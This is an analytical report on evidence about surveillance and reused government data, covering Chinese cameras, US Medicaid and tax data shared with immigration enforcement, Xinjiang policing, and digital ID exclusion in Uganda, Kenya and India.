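Most police cameras are there to catch thieves, and there is fairly good evidence that they reduce crime in China. In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that crime in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019 fell faster where cameras were denser. The effect was stronger for crimes committed in public view, as one would expect if the cameras caused the decline.

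Cities with more crime may buy more cameras, which would hide any benefit. To account for this, the researchers used the location of camera manufacturers before the rollout, since a city with a camera factory tends to install more cameras whatever its crime rate. The estimate would be wrong if the factories affected crime in some other way, for example by bringing well-paid jobs.

In a 2024 draft of the same study, Feng, Ma and colleagues estimated that preventing one crime cost about $5,922. They also found that people in cities with more cameras felt safer, were more satisfied with the government and worked longer hours, especially women. The gain in satisfaction is the hardest to interpret, because people may be grateful for safer streets or may be more careful about what they tell an interviewer in a city full of cameras. Either way, cameras that prevent theft could strengthen a government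 that also uses them against protesters.

In *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, Liang, Liu and colleagues matched camera contracts from 2013 to 2017 with a national household survey. A 10 per cent increase in camera spending per person raised residents' rating of their own safety by 0.2 units. But people who had moved from elsewhere in China felt safer only if they had strong social ties, particularly with neighbours, according to the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*. As with face recognition, the contracts measure spending, not how well the cameras worked.

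People may also get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they learn which violations go unpunished. This fading would fit the closing gap in Xu's data on political prisoners, although those data concern dissent rather than everyday rule-breaking.

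Officials often claim much larger effects. In July 2025 Hong Kong's police chief, Joe Chow, said that street crime had fallen by up to 42.5 per cent since the force began installing cameras in busy areas in April 2024, and that footage had helped to solve 351 cases (RTHK, *CCTV cameras effective in stopping crime*, 2025). The solved cases are direct evidence that the cameras helped detectives. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because "up to" gives only the best result and there is no comparison with similar streets that had no cameras. The police said they hoped to add face recognition later, so it cannot explain the fall.

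### From China to democracies

The few results from democracies concern crime more than protest. In City Journal, researchers summarise their working paper on American licence-plate readers, which photograph passing cars and use software to read the number. They found 11 per cent fewer vehicle thefts where police used the readers. This is only an association, since police forces that buy readers may make other changes at the same time. Car theft is also a favourable case for surveillance, because a stolen car carries its own identifier and the police already have a list of stolen cars to check it against. Recognising a face in a crowd is harder, as the London rail trial showed.

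The main evidence on protest is that mature democracies did not buy more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. This is only weak evidence that institutions affect how governments use the technology, because a rich democracy that wanted face recognition after a wave of protests could buy it from a domestic company, and the purchase would not appear in international trade data.

The effect on protest found in China may be smaller in a democracy. A camera discourages a protester only if she expects something bad to happen once the police know her name. Where marching is legal and courts can overturn an arrest, being recognised carries less risk. The threat may still be serious for someone without a secure right to stay in the country, or whose employer disapproves of the cause. Police forces in democracies also face restrictions, although Sania and colleagues found that users sometimes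 ignore them.

None of these studies measures whether face recognition keeps people in democracies away from protests. Researchers could use the weather method there, since many cities publish their contracts and reporters cover demonstrations more freely than in China. The method would also require cities that bought the technology at different times, and enough protests in each to detect a change.

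## Court filings and leaked documents on data reused for enforcement

Unlike contracts and crime rates, court filings can sometimes show what officials did with a particular file, because a judge may order an agency to explain where it went. Leaked manuals and lost equipment can add more evidence. In most of the cases here, people gave their details to get health care, pay tax, draw a salary or collect food, and somebody later used those details to look for them. The cases can't show how common this is, because people don't sue when officials haven't reused their data.

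### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, is run by the states, which report to a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Immigrants without legal status can't enrol, but they appear in the records because Medicaid may pay the hospital that treats them in an emergency. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), a brief by a health policy research group, quotes a promise that CMS used to make on its website: "We won't use any immigration status you share with us for immigration enforcement purposes." From at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, also had a policy of not using the data for enforcement.

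In May 2025 CMS announced a review of whether federal money had paid for the health care of people whose immigration status made them ineligible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that California, Illinois and Washington sent CMS details of noncitizens enrolled in their Medicaid programmes. In June CMS began passing Medicaid data to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE.

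The two sides formalized the arrangement on 9 July. Selected ICE employees would get direct access, for renewable two-month periods, to a national database with the records of more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. They could see names, addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, race and ethnicity. KFF notes that the agreement did not limit this access to noncitizens' records, and that its stated purpose was to find "aliens", a legal term that includes people living in the country lawfully.

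Twenty states sued on 1 July, and two more joined later. On 12 August Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) barred DHS from using the twenty states' data for immigration enforcement. He did not find the sharing unlawful in itself, but American agencies must give reasons when they drop a policy people have relied on. He called the change a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal" and saw no sign that the agencies had weighed the damage to Medicaid or considered asking only for addresses. The agencies were free to try again with reasons, and in November the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2025) published a notice that it would share the data.

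### The government's legal argument

The government relied mainly on an immigration statute that requires any federal agency to give DHS, on request, information on the "identity and location of aliens." A second statute gives the Secretary of Homeland Security access to other agencies' information. If the government is right, CMS had no power to make the promise it made to patients, a possibility Chhabria had already raised in August. ICE added that reliance on the promise by people in the country unlawfully deserved "little to no weight."

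The states answered that a right to ask for data does not give CMS a right to hand it over, and that several privacy laws forbid it. Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both points in a further order on 29 December. He wrote that DHS's entitlement would be meaningless if other agencies could refuse. The Privacy Act and the health privacy rules make exceptions for law enforcement, and the Social Security Act allows disclosure where another federal law provides for it. He called the agencies' new documents "hardly masterpieces" but found them good enough under a legal standard that defers heavily to the government.

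The judge therefore let CMS share the citizenship or immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people in the 22 states who were "not lawfully residing" in the country. If CMS could not separate their data from other people's, it could not share any of it. It also could not share health records. The government had not explained why it might want more, and its lawyers had contradicted themselves, telling him at a hearing that the policy covered only noncitizens and then writing that it did not rule out obtaining data on citizens. These limits did not apply in the other 28 states.

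### A filter without the right column

To obey the order, CMS has to know who is in the country unlawfully. KFF noted in January 2026 that the version of the database open to researchers has no field for this. The closest field marks people whom Medicaid covers only in emergencies. They include people without legal status, but also green card holders in their first five years and others in the country lawfully.

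Suppose 1,000 people carry that code and 400 of them are lawful residents. If CMS sends ICE all 1,000, it breaks the order 400 times, and better software can't separate the two groups because nobody recorded the difference. If CMS's own version is similar, the problem will grow from October 2026, when a 2025 law narrows Medicaid eligibility and refugees and people granted asylum start to appear under the same code.

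ICE could instead send CMS a list of the people it is trying to deport, and CMS could send back only their addresses. On 20 February 2026 the government's lawyers told the states that ICE had based its requests on its own removal cases. By late March they were describing a much broader transfer of data on people whom the database showed as non-citizens. The Attorney General of California's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) describes these exchanges.

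The transfer had taken place on 7 January, nine days after the order, and the file covered millions of people, including many with legal status. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), which cites court filings, reports that ICE had begun converting the file for its enforcement systems before the government disclosed the breach. The letter also describes a second breach, in which ICE gave CMS a list of nearly 6,000 refugees in Minnesota and CMS returned a spreadsheet of their details on 19 January. CMS later found that at least 50 of them were US citizens or nationals.

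Fewer than 1% of the people on the Minnesota list were known to be citizens, so by that measure the match was far more precise than the January file. But the United States admitted refugees lawfully. The problem was whom ICE asked about, and a more accurate match would have given it more refugees' addresses.

Meanwhile the states were trying to find out whom the government counted as lawfully resident. On 6 February the government's lawyers replied that a green card was "not completely determinative". In March they proposed to filter the file for people with a final removal order, working outside ICE's enforcement databases, and then offered to delete the file. The states still asked Judge Chhabria to enforce his order. At a hearing on 30 April the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for the time being (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*).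 In late May, after officials had admitted the two January transfers, Chhabria suspended the sharing.

### Copies in July

ICE was supposed to delete the January file, but some staff still had copies, according to new court filings that Joffe-Block (2026) reported on in July in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file again while sending data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE staff deleted the second copy, and their section chief, Alberto Briseno, declared that nobody had used it for law enforcement. The next day, a wider search found half a dozen users who still had the January copy. Briseno knew of no others, but he wrote that it was technically hard to promise that his staff had found every version.

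ICE had also passed the January file to Palantir, the data analytics company that runs an app ICE agents use to find people. When the states asked how the government had made sure that contractors erased the file, they learned that ICE had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was gone from the chat, which would not remove any copy already downloaded. A redacted transcript seems to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete the file. Palantir did not immediately answer when Joffe-Block asked whether it had done so.

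These filings are strong evidence of where the file went, because officials were admitting facts that hurt their own case. They do not show that agents arrested anyone because of it. The Minnesota Department of Human Services accurately tells its Medicaid members that the order prohibits CMS from sharing information about lawful residents, but CMS had already sent data on refugees in Minnesota to ICE.

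In July the government asked for more, proposing that ICE receive data on noncitizens without permanent status, a group that could include many people who live in the country legally. Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports that on 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE cannot have data on holders of valid visas. He was sceptical about including two groups with temporary permission to stay, people who came as children and people from countries in crisis. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* adds that he ordered the states and the government to agree on the order's scope. The two sides were still arguing over a temporary order fourteen months after the states sued.

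### The ELITE app

Palantir's app ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) shows agents a map of people whom ICE may be able to deport. Opening a person's entry brings up a dossier and a "confidence score" for their current address. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees CMS, and from other agencies. The news site 404 Media obtained the app's user guide, described the app in *‘ELITE’* in January 2026, and then published a version of the guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

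According to Particle News's summary of this reporting, the dossier also includes a photograph, a date of birth and an immigration file number, and the address score runs from 0 to 100. Agents can filter the map or draw a shape on it to select everyone inside. In sworn testimony about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer said agents used the app to look for "target-rich" areas and prioritized denser clusters with higher scores.

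The app links records, infers an address and helps agents decide where to go, but it collects very little data itself. The score could come from a trained model or from a fixed rule, such as counting how many recent records agree.

Such a score might steer a raid, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a score of 40 means a 40 per cent chance that the person lives at the address. One neighbourhood has 50 addresses that score 40, and another has 10 that score 90. Agents who visited every address could expect to find 20 people in the first and 9 in the second. A team that wants the most arrests would pick the first, although about 30 of its 50 visits would be to homes where the person doesn't live. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that this approach strains the law on warrants and probable cause, which requires grounds to suspect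 a particular person.

Better scores would spare some citizens a wrongful visit and lead to more arrests from the same number of visits. Whether the additional arrests are a gain or a loss depends on one's view of the deportations.

There is not enough evidence to conclude that the January file fed ELITE. 404 Media's first report appeared that same month, the health department runs many programmes besides Medicaid, and ICE could also access the 28 other states' data. Fortune (2026) asked Palantir and DHS how ICE uses the app and got no answer. It reports that in 2025 ICE gave Palantir a $30 million contract, running through 2027, for a wider platform called ImmigrationOS.

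### Tax records

Many immigrants without legal status pay income tax under a number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to help ICE find some of them, and in May a federal judge refused to block the arrangement, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The government argued that staying in the country after a final removal order can be a crime, and that the tax code lets the IRS help with criminal investigations.

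Since the 1970s, Congress has protected tax returns far more tightly than Medicaid records. Under the exception the government relied on, the requesting agency must supply the person's name and address. The IRS can then confirm or update what investigators know, but investigators can't use the exception to find someone whose address they lack.

ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned about 47,000. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington suspended the data-sharing policy as probably unlawful. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times by disclosing addresses when ICE had not supplied a proper one of its own. Linking the two agencies' records caused the harm, and poor matching limited it. A more accurate match would have returned addresses for many more than 4 per cent of the people on the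 list.

### Police data in Xinjiang

The best evidence on how police use linked data against a whole population comes from Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that is home to most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. Police there run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which draws data from checkpoints, cameras, police files and a phone app where officers record details such as a person's blood type, electricity use and car colour.

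For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch worked with a security firm to reverse-engineer a police app. They found that it listed 36 types of people for officers to watch, including people who avoid their neighbours or rarely use the front door. The app also checked phones for 51 network tools, such as WhatsApp. Much of the logic they could see consisted of simple rules that need no trained model, such as telling officers to investigate when a car's driver is not its registered owner.

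Later leaks showed that officers acted on the platform's flags, which its code alone could not prove. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published internal police bulletins. According to one, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the state's term for its detention camps, and placed 706 under criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, all of whom the platform had flagged. Only about a tenth of the entries mentioned terrorism or extremism as a reason for detention.

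Errors in the data, such as a wrongly registered car, must have sent some people to the camps. But the system mostly seems to have worked as its designers intended. It could correctly record that a woman used WhatsApp, and officers could still lock her up for it. They found her by capturing and linking data, and the harm came from the decision to treat ordinary habits as grounds for detention. With more accurate data, fewer people would have escaped notice.

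### Records that changed hands

In Afghanistan and Bangladesh the danger came from who ended up with the data.

During the war in Afghanistan, American forces scanned the fingerprints, irises and faces of many Afghans with handheld devices, and helped the Afghan government build its own databases. One was a payroll system for the army and police, meant to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who didn't exist. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021 that it held about half a million records with some 40 kinds of detail, including the names of the tribal elders who had vouched for each recruit. The Taliban took over the country that August and seized government offices and some of the devices.

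Human Rights Watch published interviews in 2022 with Afghans whom the Taliban had detained and biometrically scanned, including a former military commander. It had earlier found that Taliban fighters used the old government's employment records to identify people for arrest and execution. These accounts show that the Taliban collected biometrics and used old files, but they are weaker evidence that anyone died because of a fingerprint match, since informers and paper lists could also have identified the victims.

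The evidence that the equipment was handled carelessly is stronger. In 2022, German security researchers bought several of the devices on eBay, and one still held the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq.

A former policeman can hide his uniform and lie about his job, but his fingerprints will still identify him. An accurate database is more dangerous to him than a sloppy one, much as the completeness of Amsterdam's population register made the round-ups easier. The builders of the payroll system had honest aims and possibly saved a good deal of money. They had planned for fraud, but apparently hadn't considered what would happen to the data after a defeat.

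The Rohingya, a Muslim minority from Myanmar, fled to Bangladesh in large numbers in 2017 to escape massacres by the army. The UN refugee agency and the Bangladeshi government registered them jointly and gave each refugee a smart card for collecting aid. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had submitted data on at least 830,000 of them to Myanmar, which used it to decide whom to take back. Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 people for return. Most of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said that nobody had told them about this use, and some went into hiding in the camps when they found their names on the list.

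The refugee agency disputes this account. It says staff asked families separately whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar, told them they would not lose aid if they refused, and wanted to help them establish a right to return. An accurate record might one day help a family prove that it came from a village in Myanmar. But people queuing for a food card may not feel free to refuse, whatever the form says, and they cannot take the data back. We cannot tell from interviews with 24 people how many of the 830,000 understood the question.

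### India's voter rolls

In June 2025 India's Election Commission began to rebuild the electoral roll of Bihar, a poor state with about 79 million voters. Every voter had to return a form, and those missing from the 2003 roll also had to document their eligibility. The draft roll that August left out about 6.5 million names. The commission said these people had died or moved away, could not be found, or were on the roll twice. The Supreme Court ordered the commission to publish the names and the reasons for leaving them out, and later to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, though not of citizenship. The final roll had about 74.2 million names.

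Many of the removals were surely right, since a roll that officials seldom update still lists many people who have died. The commission then revised the rolls of other states. In West Bengal its software compared voters' entries with a roll more than twenty years old and flagged "logical discrepancies", such as a parent who seemed to be less than fifteen years older than the child. Officials called in millions of people to explain. One notice went to the economist and Nobel laureate Amartya Sen, then 92, over the recorded age gap between him and his mother.

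This kind of check relies on arithmetic using old and badly spelled records. Better linking of those records would have helped the people concerned more clearly here than in any of the other cases. It would not have solved everything, because the commission had also shifted the burden of proof to voters, and a labourer with no birth certificate can fail to meet it even if the software makes no mistakes.

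Under an October 2026 proposal to base welfare on the voter ID, a family that officials wrongly removed from the voter roll could lose its benefits as well as its votes. Jharkhand's ration cards show what can happen when officials treat a missing link as proof that a household isn't real.

### Whether court limits held

American judges decided several more cases about reused records in the autumn of 2026, with mixed results. By mid-October, a federal judge had declared illegal a project to send DHS sensitive information on millions of voters (News From The States, *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms*, 2026). A judge in Washington held that the voting laws the Justice Department cited exist to protect the right to vote, not to take it away (Law360, *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*). Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, ordered DHS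 to stop certain steps in its search for noncitizen voters because its lists included citizens who could legally vote (Lybrand and Sneed, *Judge curbs Trump administration’s hunt for noncitizen voters in some states*, 2026). Her order covered nine states (ABC News, *Judge orders Trump administration to halt noncitizen voting investigation in 9 states*, 2026).

Other judges ruled for the government. One in New York declined to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies because the charities that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). In November another judge ruled that New York City must obey a federal subpoena for information about residents of a Bronx homeless shelter, according to Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026).

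How well a record is protected therefore depends largely on which office holds it. ICE may find it nearly impossible to get a woman's address from her tax return, yet be able to get the same address on request from her Medicaid file. An objection based on accuracy, like Martínez-Olguín's, is also weaker in the long run than one based on purpose, because the government can answer the accuracy objection by cleaning its data.

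In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare by four votes to one, but limited its use for other purposes. It struck down the provision that let private companies demand the number, as well as compulsory links to bank accounts and phone numbers, and cut the time the authority could keep records of identity checks to six months. In 2019, less than a year after the judgment, Parliament amended the law to let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar with a customer's consent, and rules issued in January 2025 let other private firms apply to use it too. Consent gives customers a real choice if they can easily prove their identity another way. The court set no similar limit on using Aadhaar for welfare, and the rule on subsidised cooking gas relies on that part of the judgment.

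Kenya's government had begun to enrol everyone in a single population register, the Huduma Namba ("service number"), under a law that also allowed it to collect DNA and the GPS location of people's homes. In January 2020 the High Court struck out the DNA and GPS provisions and allowed the rest to proceed only with proper data protection rules. In October 2021, after tens of millions of people had enrolled, it held the rollout of the cards unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data, as a 2019 act required.

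The next government dropped the Huduma Namba and in 2023 introduced a similar scheme, the Maisha Namba, which gives each person a number for life. Courts suspended it in December 2023 and again in July 2024, but later allowed it to resume each time. The rulings delayed a national register and removed its most intrusive parts, but did not prevent one. The ban on collecting DNA may prove the most durable of these limits, because officials can't share data that was never collected. By contrast, Chhabria was still trying to find out in July 2026 how many copies of the January file existed.

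## Surveys and fieldwork on people left out and people who stay away

Having no record protects people from this kind of sharing but leaves them with nothing to show when they claim a service. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people, one in ten, have no official proof of identity. Researchers use surveys to count these people and fieldwork to learn what happens to them. The same methods give some evidence about people who could be on record but stay away because they fear how officials will use the information.

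### Who has no official identity

More than half of the 800 million are children whose births nobody registered. Nearly all adults in most regions now have an ID, but the share is about 80 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and below 70 per cent in nine countries. Men are significantly more likely than women to hold an ID in twelve developing economies, and the gap is widest in Niger, at 20 percentage points.

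The World Bank estimated that just over a billion people had no ID in 2017 and 850 million in 2021. Biometric Update's *Global estimate for people without ID reduced to 850M* explains that the Bank also changed its methods and sources between the two estimates, so the drop of about 150 million doesn't show how many people received an ID.

Being left out of one record often leads to being left out of others. About 41 per cent of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card, and without one they would also be shut out of a programme like Novissi.

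Not everyone who has a digital ID uses it. In the countries with an online digital identity where the World Bank asked about it, 32 per cent of adults said they owned one and 23 per cent had used it. In Turkey 81 per cent own one, but only 53 per cent have used theirs to prove their identity online, according to slides from the UN telecommunications agency ITU.

### Uganda's missing cards and wrong ages

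Uganda launched its national ID, Ndaga Muntu, in 2014, mainly for security. The general in charge described it as part of the state's "arsenal of security weapons". The government later required the ID for treatment at public health centres and for a monthly cash grant to people aged 80 and over. The system uses fingerprints, but no trained model decides who gets treatment or money.

*Chased Away and Left to Die* (Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 23 to 33 per cent of Ugandan adults had no ID card. The higher figure comes from an audit that counted 12.7 million issued cards in 2019, when Uganda had about 18.9 million adults. The lower figure comes from a minister's count of 15.23 million cards in 2020, when there were 19.7 million adults. The ID authority did not answer the researchers' request for newer data.

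Between November 2020 and May 2021, researchers spoke to more than 459 people, most of them in six districts. Of these, 263 were women and older people who had struggled to get health care or the grant because of the ID. Rebecca, who was visibly pregnant and bleeding, went to a health centre, where staff told her they would not treat her without the ID card. Okye, a blind man of 88, cannot get the grant because his card understates his age by nine years, which puts him below the age limit.

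The researchers sought out people in trouble, so the interviews can't show what share of patients the health centres turned away. But 162 health workers and administrators, who had less reason to exaggerate, described the same problems. One centre in Namayingo refused to treat a sick child whose mother had no card. The staff gave way only after the child had convulsions and an angry crowd gathered, and then stopped insisting on the card.

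Local officials also found at least 50,000 older people who had errors on their cards or had been unable to register. The statistics office projected that Uganda had about 197,700 people over 80 in 2021. If all 50,000 were over 80, these problems would have affected about a quarter of the people entitled to the grant.

Uganda's grant for older people starts at 80, but the state's records often can't show who has reached that age. Few Ugandans have a birth certificate, and many older people have never known their exact age. When the government piloted the grant, communities helped to identify who was old enough. Under the new system, village chairpersons could no longer vouch for their neighbours.

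Several organisations challenged the ID requirement in Uganda's High Court in April 2022, according to Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another*. The government has since run a second mass enrolment, from May 2025 to February 2026. Masaba (2026) reports that about 35 million people were on the register when enrolment closed, a total that must include many children. But Matooke Republic (2026) reports that the registration authority had issued only 6.4 million new IDs, enough for 37 per cent of the 17.2 million people it had expected to register.

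Parliament of Uganda's *NIRA seeks thousands of workers to clear ID backlog* (2026) reports that by September NIRA had printed about 15.4 million new ID cards and still held 5.4 million of them. Another 10.9 million people were not on the register. NIRA had 201 permanent staff who dealt with the public, and it estimated that handing out the waiting cards would take about nine months even with temporary workers.

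Going without a national ID number has since become harder. In May 2026 the tax authority told individual taxpayers to replace their taxpayer number with their national ID number before making any other transaction on its website (EY, *Uganda Revenue Authority updates registration details for all registered taxpayers*, 2026).

In October 2026 the ministry that runs the grant said it had received 43,000 complaints from people who believed they qualified but whose cards showed the wrong age (allAfrica, *43,000 Elderly Ugandans Locked Out of Sage Benefits Over National ID Errors*, 2026). The head of the programme described a mother whose card says she is 70, although her son is 80. Some of those affected can't afford to correct the card. Cioffi and colleagues put the fees for replacing or correcting one at 50,000 shillings or more, two months of the grant.

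About 318,000 people receive the grant. If every complaint were justified, and nobody else had been left out, card errors would exclude 43,000 of 361,000 eligible people, or 12 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because people who find the process intimidating may not complain, or lower, because some who do complain may be younger than 80. The 43,000 can't be compared with the earlier 50,000 to see whether exclusion has fallen, because officials went looking for the 50,000, while the 43,000 came forward themselves.

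The ministry also compares the 318,000 recipients with 2.4 million older people who might benefit. Most of that much larger gap comes from the age limit and the budget. Members of parliament have proposed lowering the limit to between 60 and 65, which would let the mother whose card gives her age as 70 qualify without a correction.

### Kenyans on the refugee list

Kenya refused ID cards to people whom its fingerprint system had identified correctly. From 1991 the UN refugee agency registered Somalis in camps near the border. During droughts, Kenyan families of Somali origin also registered there as refugees to get food. One man told Human Rights Watch (2025) that his parents took him to a camp when he was eight, after their 50 cows died.

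Every Kenyan must apply for an ID card at 18. Officials check the applicant's details and fingerprints against the refugee database and reject anyone who appears in it. Some of those rejected are Kenyans who were registered as refugees when they queued for food as children. The match identifies them correctly, but their entries give the wrong nationality, so a better matching program would only have found more of them. A list made for distributing food was reused to deny them citizenship papers.

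Human Rights Watch estimates that about 40,000 people are affected. The Standard reports that the High Court in Garissa heard of at least 14,762 people from Garissa County and 4,952 from Wajir, together about half of that estimate. On 21 January 2025 the court ruled for them, holding that citizens by birth do not lose their citizenship by registering as refugees (Kenya Law, 2025). It gave the government 60 days to remove the names of people it had already vetted and cleared, and six months to start vetting others.

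Human Rights Watch interviewed 16 people in 2021 and 2022 about how the refusals had affected them. Haki na Sheria, a Kenyan group that helped to bring the case, chose them, so they may have been worse affected than most. None could open a bank account or buy a SIM card. One had finished a college course but could not graduate because he needed an ID to rent the gown. Another could not appear on his children's birth certificates, so his brother registered both children as his own, which added two errors to the register of births.

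In one of sixteen interviews, a 34-year-old man who had recently received his ID card said he could now travel anywhere in the country, was entitled to work, and planned to go to university.

Other Kenyans still have trouble getting cards. In *Pastoralist communities in Kilifi decry discrimination in issuance of IDs*, Okwembah reports complaints from herding communities that registrars vet them rigorously despite a directive from President Ruto. As in Uganda, some finished cards are waiting in offices. More than half a million people could miss the 2027 election because they have not collected theirs, according to Thiong’o's *Why 600,000 Kenyans risk being locked out of 2027 elections*.

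### What people say Aadhaar does for them

The largest survey of people who have a new ID is *State of Aadhaar 2019* (2019), by the consultancy Dalberg. It surveyed 147,868 households across India with short questions and 19,209 people with longer ones. According to Omidyar Network India's *Aadhaar, 10 Years On*, 49 per cent had used Aadhaar to get at least one service for the first time, such as food rations, a pension or a bank account. For 8 per cent, it was their first ID of any kind. Four in five said it had made rations, pensions or the employment scheme more reliable.

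The 8 per cent figure shows the clearest gain, since those people had no other document to show. The 49 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If a bank asks everyone for Aadhaar, all its new customers will say they opened their accounts with it, including those who could have opened one earlier with a voter card.

Satisfaction is also hard to interpret. Two thirds of people who had lost access to a service because of Aadhaar still said they were satisfied with Aadhaar. Muralidharan and colleagues think this is because Indians are used to having a hard time getting what the state owes them and don't see Aadhaar as making much difference.

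Omidyar Network India, a philanthropic investor that supports digital identity, funded the survey. Its former parent, Omidyar Network, also helped fund the very critical study of Uganda, so the funding source alone does not explain the results.

### Two counts of people who got no rations

An earlier survey in the same series, IDinsight (2018), came out as the argument about Jharkhand was growing. It covered 2,947 rural households in Andhra Pradesh, Rajasthan and West Bengal between November 2017 and February 2018. Of the people with an Aadhaar number, 8.8 per cent reported a mistake in their name, age, address or other details, one and a half times the rate for voter cards.

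The Center for Global Development's *Does Digital ID Improve Governance?* reports the survey as finding that some 2 per cent of people were excluded from rations in one of the previous three months because of linking errors, failed fingerprint checks or poor connections. That figure is for Rajasthan, where the rate was 2.2 per cent. In the other two states it was 0.8 per cent. IDinsight calls these monthly rates. If different households missed out each month, 2.2 per cent a month would add up to about 6 per cent over three months.

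The survey estimated that 2 million people a month were affected. The Jharkhand trial estimated that 1.5 to 2 million people lost access at some point. These similar totals are not directly comparable, because Jharkhand is a single state that the survey did not visit and the studies addressed different questions.

| | State of Aadhaar, 2017–18 | Jharkhand trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 2,947 rural households in three other states | About 3,800 households with ration cards |
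| When | November 2017 to February 2018 | The rollout of 2016 and 2017, including the cuts in grain shipments from July 2017 |
| What it measured | Whether people missed rations, and the reason they gave | How much more often households got nothing than a comparison group or the earlier trend would suggest |
| Result | 0.8 to 2.2 per cent missed rations for reasons related to Aadhaar | 2.4 percentage points more got nothing under fingerprint checks, and a further 4.3 to 13 points in the first month of the cuts |

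The survey is weakest where it relies on people's reasons for missing rations. In Rajasthan 6.5 per cent missed rations for reasons unrelated to Aadhaar, and the Center for Global Development gives the example of a dealer who had run out of grain. But in Jharkhand some dealers ran out because the government had used the Aadhaar records to cut their deliveries. Someone sent home from such a shop would truthfully say that the dealer had no rice, and a survey that relied on this answer would count the cause as unrelated to Aadhaar. The trial compared areas, so it could detect the effect whatever reason people gave.

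A survey can also overstate the harm. Some people who blame Aadhaar would have missed their rations under the old system, when dealers kept grain for themselves. Researchers at the Center for Global Development found it hard in their own work to tell whether "exclusion" meant an inconvenience, a delay or getting nothing. In the 2019 survey, 0.8 per cent of people had lost a key welfare service for reasons related to Aadhaar. Muralidharan and colleagues cite 2.5 per cent from the same survey for people excluded from a key service because of Aadhaar, which apparently includes people who had not received the service before.

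National averages also don't show who these people are. The 2019 survey found that homeless people and people of a third gender were less likely than others to have Aadhaar and more likely to lose services because of it. Household surveys reach few people who live on the street.

The survey therefore does not contradict the trial. It covers an ordinary winter in three states, two of which had fairly few problems, while the trial covers a period when a government changed its rules quickly and cut supplies. Neither gives a rate for the whole of India.

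### People who stay away

Many of the Kenyans whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had no identity card and stayed at home at night because they feared police checkpoints. Other people have valid papers, or could get them, but avoid clinics, tax offices or payment apps because of what the resulting record might lead to.

This became a practical question in the United States in 2025, when health and tax agencies began sharing data with immigration officers. In a national survey by KFF and *The New York Times* that autumn, close to half of the immigrants likely to lack legal status said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration worries. The share among all immigrants was much smaller. The survey can't separate the effect of data sharing from that of raids and arrests, which increased in the same months. Similar fears existed before 2025. In an Urban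 Institute survey in December 2018, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said that someone in the family had avoided public benefits for fear of losing the chance of a green card.

Attendance records measure behaviour without relying on what people tell interviewers. Thomas Dee, an economist at Stanford, found that daily absences rose by 22 per cent in five school districts in California's Central Valley after immigration raids there in January 2025. But the raids caused this rise, and no one had shared the children's school records.

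The closest thing to a test of linked data comes from an older programme, Secure Communities, which from 2008 sent the fingerprints of everyone arrested by local police to the immigration authorities. Because it reached different counties at different times, the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang could use it as a natural experiment. They found that Hispanic citizens, whom the government could not deport, became less likely to enrol in food aid and subsidised health insurance. The drop was larger in households that also included non-citizens, and smaller in cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers. The programme brought deportations as well as data links, so the study measures their combined effect.

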